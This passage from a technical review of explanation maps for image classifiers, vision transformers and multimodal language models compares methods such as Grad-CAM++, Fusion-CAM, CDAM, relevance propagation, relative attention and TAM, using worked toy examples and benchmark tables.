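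The benchmark retrains the network because blanking pixels creates artefacts. A network that has never seen images with holes in them may fail because of the holes, even if the missing pixels were unimportant, but one trained on such images can adapt. Retraining takes a lot of computation, since every method needs a new network at every level of removal, and the benchmark repeated each training run five times. The test can also miss important pixels if the image repeats their information elsewhere, because accuracy may not fall until every copy is gone.

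Mundhenk and colleagues trained new ResNet-50s on ImageNet. They summed the accuracies over several levels of keeping, did the same for removal, and subtracted the removal total from the keeping total. For Grad-CAM++, they explained the class the network predicted, because using the correct label would have given the method an unfair advantage.

| Map | Keep (higher is better) | Remove (lower is better) | Difference |
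|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, five layers weighted equally | 3.62 | 2.46 | 1.15 |
| Activations, layers weighted by performance | 3.61 | 2.31 | 1.30 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3.64 | 2.27 | 1.37 |
| Gradient, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 3.52 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| Activations × Grad-CAM++ | 3.66 | 2.22 | 1.44 |

The product did better than either of its parts on both tests. Its gain over Grad-CAM++ is only 0.07 summed over all levels of keeping and removal, so accuracy improves only slightly at each level. The averaged gradient came close to the product overall and was better at removal, but it takes 15 backward passes per image. The product is more practical for a device with little computing power.

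Later studies found two problems with the retraining test. One is that the shape of the holes can reveal the class. If a map blanks out the exact outline of a bird, the new network can learn to recognise birds from that outline. Accuracy then stays high after removal, which wrongly counts against the map. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this class information leakage and fills the holes with noisy interpolated values, which make the missing pixels hard for a network to detect. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, tests with and without retraining then agreed well enough that the paper dropped the retraining. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this remedy relies on the properties of images and doesn't carry over to other kinds of data.

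Leakage could bias the comparison between activation maps and class maps. The shape of a Grad-CAM++ mask depends on the class that the original network predicted, so it could give the new network information about the label. This would raise the keep-test score of any map that includes class information, including the product, and lower its removal-test score. The product beat Grad-CAM++ and the activations on both tests, so leakage is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

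The other problem is a bias toward blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps in ways that couldn't add information about the network, and this often improved the maps' scores. Blurrier masks consistently did better on three image collections, and the pattern also appeared in the version without retraining. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect. Its detailed maps scored slightly below Grad-CAM's, and smoothing them closed the gap.

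This may help explain why Grad-CAM++ scored so high with only a 7 by 7 grid, a result that surprised Mundhenk and colleagues. But the product has much finer detail than Grad-CAM++, so a bias toward blur should have lowered its score. The small gain from multiplying is therefore more credible than the ranking of the single maps.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) notes that retraining also creates a new network, so the results may not hold for the original network that produced the map. The test measures whether the map found pixels from which some network can learn the class. The original network may have relied on other pixels, and a map that correctly showed them could still score badly.

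### Between a sum and a product

*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) is meant to avoid both the veto and the indiscriminate addition when merging Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. Score-CAM masks the image with each channel's activations and weights the channel by the resulting class score. Grad-CAM tends to mark too little of an object, while Score-CAM tends to blur its edges. Both produce class maps, so the method doesn't add salience to a task prior, but it involves the same choice of how to merge two maps.

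Dekdegue and colleagues object to multiplication because of the veto. An earlier method, Increment-CAM, multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a second map derived from it, and they argue that a value near zero in either map can erase regions that mattered to the network. Their own method has four steps:

1. Set the lowest 10% of values in the Grad-CAM map to zero, to remove background noise.
2. Multiply the image by each map and measure the class score, minus the score for a black image. The result is the map's weight.
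3. Add the two maps with these weights.
4. Compare this sum with the Score-CAM map at each pixel, after weighting both by their scores. Where they agree, use the larger value, and where they disagree, move towards the average.

If the two values at a pixel are L₁ and L₂, their similarity is S = 1 − |L₁ − L₂|, and the merged value is

S · max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − S) · (L₁ + L₂)/2

The formula doesn't quite reinforce places where the maps agree, although Dekdegue and colleagues describe it that way. If d is the difference between the two values, the larger value is the average plus d/2, so the formula simplifies to the average plus d(1 − d)/2. The extra term is zero when the maps agree exactly or differ by 1, and largest, at 0.125, when they differ by 0.5.

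| Values in the two maps | Average | Product | Fusion-CAM rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.675 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The rule thus averages the two maps and adds extra value where they disagree moderately. It never removes a location that is strong in one map, but like any sum, it also keeps an error from one map at about half its strength. The two maps are also similar partly by construction, because the sum from step 3 already contains the Score-CAM map.

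The tests multiply each image by its map, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright, and run the network again. The average drop is the average percentage by which the class score falls, with any rise counted as zero. The average increase is the share of images for which the score rises. Another test reveals the pixels in order of importance (insertion) and, separately, removes them in the same order (deletion). Its score is the average confidence during insertion minus the average during deletion. The results below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

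| Map | Average drop (%, lower is better) | Average increase (%) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32 | 30.15 | 42.96 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13 | 32.85 | 43.77 |
| Group-CAM | 19.29 | 32.25 | 47.62 |
| Union-CAM | 16.34 | 38.00 | 44.61 |
| Grad-CAM + Score-CAM | 17.96 | 36.75 | – |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25 | 42.25 | 47.86 |

A plain sum of Grad-CAM and Score-CAM did better than either map alone on the first two measures. Removing noise lowered the average drop only from 17.96% to 17.10%. Adding weights to the plain sum lowered it to 15.26%, and the full method reached 13.25%. Fusion-CAM also had the best average drop and average increase on PASCAL VOC and on four collections of diseased-plant images.

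These two measures favour the method somewhat, though. Its weights come from the class score on the masked image, which the average drop also measures. A map that leaves more of the image visible also tends to have a smaller drop, and a map with a value of 1 everywhere has none. The rule in step 4 can only raise values above the average, so it tends to leave more of the image visible than averaging does.

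The advantage almost disappears on insertion and deletion, which depend only on the order of the pixels. Fusion-CAM scored 47.86 and Group-CAM, which merges no finished maps, scored 47.62. On deletion alone, Grad-CAM did slightly better than Fusion-CAM, with 18.23 against 19.26 (lower is better). The main comparison also omits Increment-CAM and a plain product of Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, so it doesn't show whether avoiding the veto helped. Fusion-CAM takes about 4.2 seconds per ImageNet image, nearly all of it to compute the Score-CAM map, while Grad-CAM takes 0.03 seconds.

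## How is class information added to a vision transformer's attention?

A vision transformer's self-attention weights can be used directly as a heat map, but this map shows bottom-up salience and doesn't depend on the class. Most methods add class information afterwards, using gradients of a class score. A few build it into the network during training.

### Patches and the class token

A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that describes the patch and its position. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. The network adds one more token, the class token, which collects information about the whole image.

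The tokens pass through a stack of blocks, 12 in ViT-B/16. Each block has a self-attention layer, where tokens exchange information. Every token produces a query, a key and a value, which are vectors computed with learned weights. The class token's weight on token i is

A_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m / √d)

where q is the class token's query, k_i is the key of token i and d is the length of these vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer adds the weighted sum of the values, Σ_i A_i v_i, to what the class token already contains. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

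The usual attention map shows the class token's weights in the last layer, averaged over the attention heads and laid out on the grid of patches. The classifier head computes the logits from the class token after this layer, so the formula for A_i doesn't include the classifier head or a class. Replacing the classifier head with one for a completely different set of classes would leave the map for a given image unchanged.

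A token can also receive high attention without being important for the class, as Eshghi and colleagues note. Its effect depends not only on its attention weight but also on its value vector and on how the head uses the result.

### Objects without labels, and stray tokens

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains a network without labels by having it match another network's outputs for different views of the same image. After this training, the class token's attention in the last layer followed the outlines of objects. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), masks made from these attention weights overlapped the true outlines by 45.9% on PASCAL VOC, compared with 27.3% for a transformer trained with labels.

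Many other transformers have messier attention maps, with a few very high weights on plain background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these weights to outlier tokens. In a large model trained with DINOv2, DINO's successor, about 2% of the tokens were outliers, with norms roughly ten times those of the others. A simple classifier could identify types of car from a single outlier token with 85.2% accuracy, compared with 10.8% from a normal patch token. Outlier tokens were worse for predicting their own position in the image (22.8% accuracy, against 41.7% for normal tokens). Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

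To fix this, they trained the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, which it can use for storage and discards at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots. With registers, a method that finds objects without labels improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on VOC07 images when using DINOv2, but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes the stray tokens without retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create them.

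In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps. They also found stray tokens in smaller models, where Darcet and colleagues had not expected them. In one DINOv2 model, a bright spot in the attention map didn't coincide with a high-norm token, so the two can occur separately.

A clean attention map can still be misleading. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) made the last layer of DINOv2 models draw on either the patches alone or the registers alone. In the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the same output as usual. In the two larger models they did not, and in the largest, the registers alone came closer to the usual output, so an attention map of the patches leaves out the output's main source. Lappe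 and Giese found a similar problem in large models without registers, because the class token itself carries information forward from earlier layers.

### Class-discriminative attention maps

Class-discriminative attention maps (CDAM) add the class through a gradient. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, compute them in four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the normalised tokens that enter the last self-attention layer.
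2. Continue to the classifier head and choose a class c, with logit f_c.
3. Compute the gradient of f_c with respect to every number in the recorded tokens.
4. Multiply each number by its gradient and add up the products within each token.

The score for token i is therefore

S_i,c = Σ_j T_ij · ∂f_c/∂T_ij

where T_ij is the j-th number in the token. This is gradient times activation, applied to the input of the last attention layer. Class information enters through f_c, and the scores can be negative.

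The toy picture of a cat, a dog and a fence shows what the gradient adds. Suppose the three patches' value vectors are the earlier activations, (4, 0, 2), (0, 3, 2) and (0, 0, 5), the head has the same output weights as before, and the class token's attention weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If we hold the attention weights fixed and ignore any further processing, each patch's score is its attention weight times its evidence for the class.

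| Patch | Attention | Evidence for "cat" | Map for "cat" | Evidence for "dog" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Dog | 0.4 | −2 | −0.8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Fence | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The attention map is highest on the cat for both classes. Multiplying it by the class evidence moves the peak to the dog when the target class is "dog". The fence scores low for both classes because the class token barely attends to it.

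The full gradient also includes the effect of a token on the attention weights, so the product in the table is only an approximation. Even so, a token with no attention gets no credit. Brocki and colleagues observed this in all their experiments but had no theoretical explanation for it. It follows from the softmax. In the last layer, a patch can influence the class token through its value, which the layer multiplies by A_i, or by shifting the attention weights. If s_i is the patch's score before the softmax, the derivatives for the second route are

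∂A_i/∂s_i = A_i(1 − A_i) and ∂A_m/∂s_i = −A_m · A_i for every other token m

Every term contains A_i, so both routes contribute nothing when A_i is zero. This keeps the background clean but hides what happened in earlier layers. If a patch showing the cat's stripes passed its information to a neighbouring patch and then received no attention itself, CDAM would assign the relevance to the neighbour. If the information went to a register or straight to the class token, it wouldn't appear on the map. Brocki and colleagues state that CDAM explains only the last block and the head.

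Brocki and colleagues also propose two averaged versions of CDAM. Smooth CDAM adds a little random noise to the recorded tokens 50 times and averages the resulting maps. Integrated CDAM averages the gradients over 50 steps between all-zero tokens and the actual tokens. Both require more computation, so they recommend trying the plain version first.

### Concepts from example images

CDAM can also explain a concept for which the network has no output unit. The user collects images that share the concept and averages their final class tokens into one vector, l_c. The dot product of l_c with the class token l of a new image then measures how similar they are, and it replaces the logit:

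S_i,c = Σ_j T_ij · ∂(l · l_c)/∂T_ij

The task prior is now a set of pictures, so the method works on self-supervised models without a classifier head. With ten pictures of stripes, the map highlighted a zebra's body but not a cheetah's. With ten pictures of animal tails, the map highlighted the cheetah's tail instead.

The concept may not exactly match what the user intended. Brocki and colleagues built a "hammer" concept from 30 images in that ImageNet class and applied it to a picture of several tools. The map mainly highlighted the hammer, but it also gave positive scores to the wooden handles of screwdrivers, presumably because many of the example hammers had wooden handles. In another picture, the "zebra" concept highlighted wrinkles on an elephant's trunk.

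### A test with two objects in the picture

Brocki and colleagues tested the maps on 1,000 ImageNet images that contain several objects. They used a small transformer trained with DINO and added a linear classifier.

To measure faithfulness, they ranked the pixels by the map and blurred them step by step, starting with the most important. If the map is good, the logit falls quickly. They then repeated the test starting with the least important pixels, where the logit should stay high for as long as possible. The score is the area between the two logit curves.

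Class discrimination compares two such scores. Suppose a picture shows a burger and a hot dog. Both scores measure the burger logit, but the first uses the burger map to choose the pixels and the second uses the hot dog map. Subtracting the second score from the first gives zero if the map doesn't depend on the class. The last column of the table gives faithfulness on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. Higher is better in every column.

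| Map | Faithfulness, several objects | Class discrimination | Faithfulness, random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 393 | 0 | 771 |
| Relevance propagation | 643 | 293 | 957 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | 681 | 733 |
| CDAM | 632 | 739 | 623 |
| Integrated CDAM | 669 | 708 | 753 |
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 823 | 890 |

On images with several objects, CDAM was much more faithful than the attention map. CDAM's class discrimination exceeded its faithfulness because its map for the wrong class scored about −107, which means that map tended to rank the target object's pixels among the least important. Relevance propagation was about as faithful as CDAM, but its map for the wrong class still scored 350, so more than half of its faithfulness came from regions that ranked high for both classes.

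The advantage disappeared on random images, where the attention map scored 771 and CDAM only 623. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a map can find the important pixels without class information. CDAM did worse mainly at picking the most important pixels. Averaging over noisy copies raised CDAM's score to 890, which suggests that the plain gradients are noisy. Relevance propagation scored highest on these images, despite its weak class discrimination.

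Lung scans are a practical case where salience isn't enough. Brocki and colleagues trained a model to classify nodules as benign or malignant, and its attention almost always fell on the nodule, whatever the diagnosis. They also trained a second model to predict eight properties of a nodule. For this model, CDAM highlighted the nodule's edge when the chosen output was the margin and its body when the output was the diameter. But these are visual examples and don't measure how faithful the maps were.

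### Relevance propagation through all the layers

Relevance propagation also takes the earlier layers into account. It builds on attention rollout, which averages the heads' attention weights for every pair of tokens into one matrix per layer, then adds the identity matrix to represent what each token keeps of itself. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers estimates how much of each patch reached the class token by any route, but this estimate isn't specific to any class.

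Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, add the class at every layer. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

Ā = mean over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ A)

The method starts with a matrix R equal to the identity matrix. At each layer, from first to last, it replaces R with R + Ā · R. The map is the class token's row of the final R.

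With one layer and one head, the toy map for "cat" would be 2.5, 0 and 0.25, the same as in the CDAM table but without the dog's negative value. With two layers, the final matrix is

R = I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂ · Ā₁

The last term covers patches whose information went to another patch in the first layer and from there to the class token in the second. A patch can therefore receive credit even if it has no attention in the last layer. This is an advantage over CDAM, but the method can't show evidence against a class.

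*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) presented an earlier version, which multiplied the gradients by LRP relevance scores instead of by the attention weights. This required special rules for every kind of layer. The later, simpler version did almost as well. In a deletion test on ImageNet, based on accuracy (lower is better), the earlier version scored 17.0 and the later one 17.3, compared with 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for the last layer's attention map.

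Those scores are for maps of the class that the network predicted. Using the correct class improved the simpler version's score only from 17.3 to 16.7. Some improvement is expected if the maps depend on the class, but it is small because the prediction is often correct. In the earlier version, replacing the gradients with plain attention weights worsened the score only from 17.0 to 18.2. Class information therefore has little effect on scores in a test on mostly single objects.

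Grad-CAM scored 34.1 in this test, the worst of these methods, although it did well in Brocki and colleagues' comparison. The two studies adapted it differently. The classification head receives only the class token, so the gradient at the network's final output is zero for every patch, and Grad-CAM has to be applied at an earlier point. Chefer and colleagues applied it to the attention weights of the last layer. A poor Grad-CAM result on a transformer may therefore apply only to the adaptation tested.

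### Filtering the heads

Averaging the heads can bury a clear signal from one of them under flat maps from the others. Ayyar and colleagues filter the heads first, in a method they call RFEM:

1. For each head, add the identity matrix to its attention weights in every layer and multiply the results across the layers.
2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values in the resulting matrix.
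3. Set values of at least μ + Kσ to 1 and all others to 0, where the user chooses K.
4. Add up the filtered matrices, weighting each head by its largest value before filtering, and take the class token's row.

These steps do not depend on the class, since the threshold only selects unusually high values. A variant, RFEM-Class, adds class information by multiplying the attention weights by their gradients for the chosen class before step 1.

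One weakness is that step 1 combines heads that have the same number, such as the third head of every layer. The numbering is arbitrary, so renumbering the heads within a layer wouldn't change the network's output, but it could change the map.

Ayyar and colleagues' comparison on photographs of Mexican buildings can roughly separate the effect of class gradients from that of filtering. SAW, an older method, multiplies attention by class gradients and then applies rollout without filtering.

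| Map | Filter | Class gradient | Correlation with human gaze | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | No | No | 0.410 | 0.345 |
| RFEM | Yes | No | 0.450 | 0.323 |
| SAW | No | Yes | 0.458 | 0.296 |
| RFEM-Class | Yes | Yes | 0.489 | 0.282 |

Filtering and class gradients each helped, and the combination did best. Class gradients improved deletion more than filtering. All these differences are small compared with the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of about 0.17 for the gaze correlation. On 5,000 ImageNet images, class gradients raised RFEM's score only from 8.05 to 8.33 on a test much like Brocki and colleagues' faithfulness measure. AttnLRP, a recent form of LRP for transformers, reached 8.69.

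RFEM-Class took 0.03 seconds per image, while Chefer and colleagues' earlier version took 0.18. But none of these tests compared maps for two objects in the same picture, so they don't show how well RFEM-Class separates classes.

### One token for each class

In *Know Your Attention Maps*, Hanna and Borth (2025) give their transformer a separate class token for every class, each with its own query. The attention formula therefore gives a different map for each class, without any gradients. They wanted the network to outline objects after training only on labels for whole images.

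Even when each class has its own token, the "dog" token could learn to carry evidence for "cat". To discourage this, Hanna and Borth randomly select half of the tokens for classes that aren't in the training image and set their final outputs to zero. They never zero the tokens for classes that are in the image. The network therefore can't depend on the "dog" token to recognise a cat when there is no dog in the image, so it learns to put that evidence in the "cat" token.

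They also add a register and train the network to switch off unneeded heads, about two thirds of the total. To make a segmentation, they apply a threshold to the attention map of each predicted class and layer the maps so that the class with the highest logit is on top. On the PASCAL VOC validation images, the masks overlapped the true outlines by 73.7% on average, slightly more than the 73.5% for DuPL, the best earlier single-stage method.

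They then trained a standard segmentation network on these masks and measured the effect of leaving out each component:

| Version | PASCAL VOC (%) | COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.7 | 43.2 |
| Without token masking | 71.6 | 41.9 |
| Without the register | 72.3 | 42.8 |
| Without removing heads | 72.0 | 41.7 |

Without masking, the network often found the right shapes but assigned them to the wrong classes, as one would expect if attention supplies the outlines and masking ties them to classes. But removing masking reduced overlap by only about one percentage point, so the separate tokens must already do much to tie outlines to classes.

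These results measure localisation but not faithfulness, because Hanna and Borth didn't test whether altering the highlighted patches changes the prediction. Their method also requires training a new network, so it can't explain an existing classifier. It needs one token per class, which would mean 1,000 for ImageNet.

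## How does a question steer the map in a multimodal model?

A multimodal language model takes an image and a text, such as a question about the image, as input and generates its answer one token at a time. It has an output unit for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, so the answer token takes the place of a classifier's chosen class. The question is also part of the task prior, but because it is an input, changing it changes the model's activations, unlike switching a classifier's map from "cat" to "dog". The model's attention can therefore depend on the task without any gradients.

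### From the answer to the patches

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, traced attention from the first answer token back to the image. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model.) In the models they studied, an image encoder turns the patches into features, a connector converts the features into image tokens, and a language model reads these tokens followed by the question. The tracing has three steps:

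1. Record the attention weights from the first answer position to the image tokens in one layer of the language model, averaged over the heads.
2. Record how much each image token draws on each patch, averaged over the connector's heads.
3. For each patch, multiply the two weights along every route from the answer to that patch, and add up the products.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, has one image token per patch, so step 1 already gives the map. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL convert the patches into a fixed number of tokens. Suppose the answer gives one of these tokens a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3. If the first takes 0.8 of its content from the cat's patch and the second takes 0.2, the cat's patch scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

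Each combination of layers gives its own map, so InstructBLIP has 192. Zhang and colleagues used a small set of questions to choose one combination per model. For LLaVA-1.5, averaging relative attention (described next) over all layers worked about as well as the chosen combination.

### Dividing by a general description

Models attend to some patches whatever the question is, for instance patches that serve as registers. To remove these, Zhang and colleagues run the model again with the instruction "Write a general description of the image." They then divide the two maps at each patch:

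R_i = A_i(question) / A_i(general description)

They call the result relative attention. The table below uses made-up weights for a question about a street sign. The last column adds a constant of 0.05 to the denominator.

| Patch | Question | General description | Ratio | Ratio with constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Stray background patch | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.86 |
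| Sky | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 20 | 0.004 |

The sign's ratio is 5. The stray patch has the highest attention for the question, but its ratio is 1 because the question did not change its attention.

The division has a simple form for a single attention head in LLaVA-1.5. The image comes before the question, and each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so a patch has the same key k_i under both prompts. Only the query at the answer position changes, from q′ for the general description to q for the question. The ratio is then

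R_i = C · exp((q − q′) · k_i / √d)

where C is the same for every patch. Dividing the weights therefore amounts to subtracting the queries, and a patch that matches both queries equally well gets only the constant C. Zhang and colleagues average the heads before dividing, so their maps don't follow this formula exactly.

Division can also correct other maps for bottom-up salience. In the toy picture of a cat, a dog and a fence, the Excitation Backprop map for "cat" has values of 0.59, 0.12 and 0.29 at the three places, whose shares of the summed activations are 0.375, 0.31 and 0.31. Dividing the map by these shares gives 1.57, 0.38 and 0.94. The cat gets much more of the map than its activations alone would predict, the dog much less, and the fence about as much.

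The sky has the highest ratio in the table because its denominator is tiny, even though it gets hardly any attention under either prompt. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) fix this in *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* by adding 0.05 to the denominator. They assume that attention at each patch is the product of visual noise from the image and a signal from the question, and that a prompt for a general description brings out only the noise. Under these assumptions, dividing recovers the signal, provided that the noise is much larger than 0.05.

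That condition is hard to meet. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 patches, so the average patch gets at most 0.0017 of the attention. Unless the software first rescales the weights, which the published algorithm doesn't do, the constant is larger than almost every denominator and the map stays close to the undivided map. In the table, the stray patch again scores slightly higher than the sign when the constant is included.

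Dividing the question's attention by the general attention still helped in one of Ge and colleagues' tests. Their method, CARVE, blanks out the regions with low scores, enlarges the rest and reruns the question on the result. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 75.0% to 82.0%. Using the question's attention alone gave 78.6%, and subtracting the general attention did no better, at about 78.4%. On charts and science questions, dividing added 0.2 points or less.

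Ge and colleagues also report that attention under the general description was close to uniform, which they take as support for their assumption. But dividing by exactly uniform attention wouldn't change the ranking of the patches, so any benefit must come from the places where the attention isn't uniform.

### Two maps from gradients

Gradient-weighted attention needs no general description. Zhang and colleagues take v, the log probability of the most likely first answer token, and multiply each attention weight by its gradient, with negative gradients set to zero:

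Ã = A ⊙ max(0, ∂v/∂A)

They do this for the weights in both tracing steps, then combine them. Chefer and colleagues' relevance propagation accumulates the same product over all the layers. The task prior now includes the answer token as well as the question. If the model answers wrongly, this map explains the wrong answer, whereas relative attention doesn't refer to any particular answer.

The other map, the input gradient, measures how much v changes with each pixel's colour values, without using attention. These gradients are sometimes high in flat areas such as a blue sky, so Zhang and colleagues keep them only where an edge filter finds detail, then average them within each patch. The filter adds bottom-up salience that comes from the picture, not the network. If the network had relied on the colour of the sky, the filtered map wouldn't show it.

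### The right place and the wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues used 4,370 TextVQA questions for which they had marked the location of the answer in the image. They divided the relative attention inside the marked box by the average for all boxes of the same size. This ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers of all four models, and it was about as high when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. Even when the ratio was above 1, another part of the image could have higher relative attention than the marked box.

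The models seem to have found the text but been unable to read it. LLaVA-1.5 was right 39.4% of the time when the answer covered less than 0.5% of the image, and 50.7% when it covered at least 5%. Adding an enlarged crop around the marked answer raised accuracy to 70.0% for the smallest answers and 57.0% for the largest. The commercial model GPT-4o also improved on the smallest answers, from 65.8% to 75.6%.

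Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found the same mismatch in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL model families. Deeper layers attended more to the evidence people had marked than to the rest of the image, even when the model's answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that patterns the language model learned from text can override the image. In one case, a model wrongly connected the brand name "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in text. They improved accuracy across these families by highlighting the attended regions without enlarging them, so poor resolution is unlikely to explain every error.

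*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the relevant details in pictures of three-legged animals and altered flags and car logos, but memorised knowledge still strongly influenced its answers. An attention map can therefore highlight the right details even when the answer comes largely from memorised knowledge.

### What does a better crop prove?

Zhang and colleagues also used their maps to choose crops automatically. They slide windows of several sizes over the map and find the position where each size has the highest total. From these, they choose the window whose total differs most from those of its neighbours, and give the model the enlarged crop along with the original image. The table shows accuracy (%) on TextVQA and on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in very large photographs.

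| Map used for cropping | LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | LLaVA-1.5, V* | InstructBLIP, TextVQA | InstructBLIP, V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 47.8 | 42.4 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Relative attention | 55.2 | 62.3 | 45.4 | 42.4 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 56.1 | 57.1 | 45.7 | 37.7 |
| Input gradient | 51.7 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 37.2 |

All three maps helped both models. On V*, however, much of LLaVA-1.5's gain came from an extra step, in which Zhang and colleagues divided each photograph into blocks and computed a map for each. Without this step, relative attention reached only 47.6%. The maps helped less with questions about counting or about relations between objects, partly because the method can crop only one region.

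A gain from cropping shows that the map located a region with useful information and that the model could use this information once it was larger. It doesn't show that the model relied on that region for its original answer, because crops chosen without the map also help. People drew boxes around the answers without knowing anything about the network, and cropping to those boxes improved accuracy on small text far more than the automatic crops did overall. Choosing the crop with a separate vision model (SAM, YOLO or CLIP) raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA to between 48.6% and 49.4%. The model's own maps did better, so they contain useful information about location that these tools missed.

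The test can even give a faithful map a low score. If a model misreads a sign because of a nearby logo, a good explanation of the wrong answer should highlight the logo, but cropping the image to the logo would not improve the model's next answer.

The gain from cropping also depends on how well the model performs without it. Ge and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B images of 448 by 448 pixels, and it scored 50.3% on V*. *LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allowed the same model up to 3.2 million pixels, and it scored 75.9%. Adding Zhang and colleagues' cropping method left that score unchanged. A newer model or a larger input can therefore remove the gain even if the map is just as good.

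### When attention chooses the wrong object

Shen and colleagues describe three ways question-guided attention can fail to select the right region. It may cover only one of the objects the question mentions, as when a model attended to a steel ladder but missed the wagon. It may land on something more conspicuous, such as an adult when the question is about a child. In a crowd, it may merge several people into one region, which makes counting harder.

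LookWise first has the model extract the target from the question, for example "wagon". It then prompts the model with "where is the wagon" and takes the attention from the target's token to the image. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on V* from 75.9% to 85.9%. On A-OKVQA, where questions depend more on general knowledge, accuracy rose only from 71.6% to 72.0%.

LookWise also crops only when the model's confidence in its first answer is low. When asked what a driver is prohibited from doing on a street, the model correctly answered "speeding", but it changed its answer to "slow down" after it was given a crop of a "SLOW DOWN" sign. Skipping unnecessary crops raised accuracy on V* slightly further, to 86.4%, and on A-OKVQA to 73.1%.

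Naming the target narrows the task prior, which makes the map more useful for locating objects. But the map then shows where the model locates the target, such as a wagon, when asked to find it, rather than what the model attended to while answering the original question.

### A map for every word

A caption contains many tokens, and each can have its own map. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, start with a CAM for the token, computed from the patches' final features, with negative values set to zero. In one picture, the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate, which the caption had already mentioned. Their method, TAM, removes this interference in four steps:

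1. Compute the same kind of map for every token in the prompt and for every earlier token in the answer.
2. Average these maps into an interference map E, giving more weight to tokens that the network relates closely to the current one. Repeats of the current token get no weight.
3. Subtract s · E from the current map A, with s chosen by least squares to make the remainder as small as possible.
4. Reduce the noise with a filter that sorts the values in each 3 by 3 window and gives the middle ones the most weight. Then set negative values to zero.

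The least-squares solution is s = (A · E) / (E · E), so step 3 removes the part of A that lies in the same direction as E, much as CASE does with gradients. Suppose the map for "fork" is 4 at the fork, 3 at the plate and 1 at the tablecloth, and E is 1, 4 and 1 at the same places. Then s is 17/18, or about 0.94, and the remainder is 3.1, −0.8 and 0.1, so the plate disappears from the map. If the fork were on the plate, however, the subtraction could also remove part of the fork.

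On captions written by Qwen2-VL-2B, TAM raised the average overlap between a word's map and the object it names from 21.2% to 27.4%. Most of that gain came from the filter. The subtraction mainly cleared the maps for words such as "is" and "the", which shouldn't highlight anything. Li and colleagues found improvements in all seven models they tested.

These results measure localisation. The map's values don't add up to the logit, as they would in an ordinary CAM, because the network computes the token's logit from the features at the last text position and no later layer uses the patches' final features. The map therefore shows which patches the network associates with the word "fork", not how much they contributed to the word's logit. Because the image comes before the question, the map before subtraction would be the same for any question.

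Li and colleagues say their measures test plausibility, not faithfulness. They argue that faithfulness tests are invalid for these models because masking part of the image changes the generated text, leaving no fixed output to compare. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, avoid this problem by keeping the original caption. They mask the image, give the model the caption up to a certain point, and measure the probability of the next original word. The table shows the average probability on the insertion test (higher is better) and the deletion test (lower is better).

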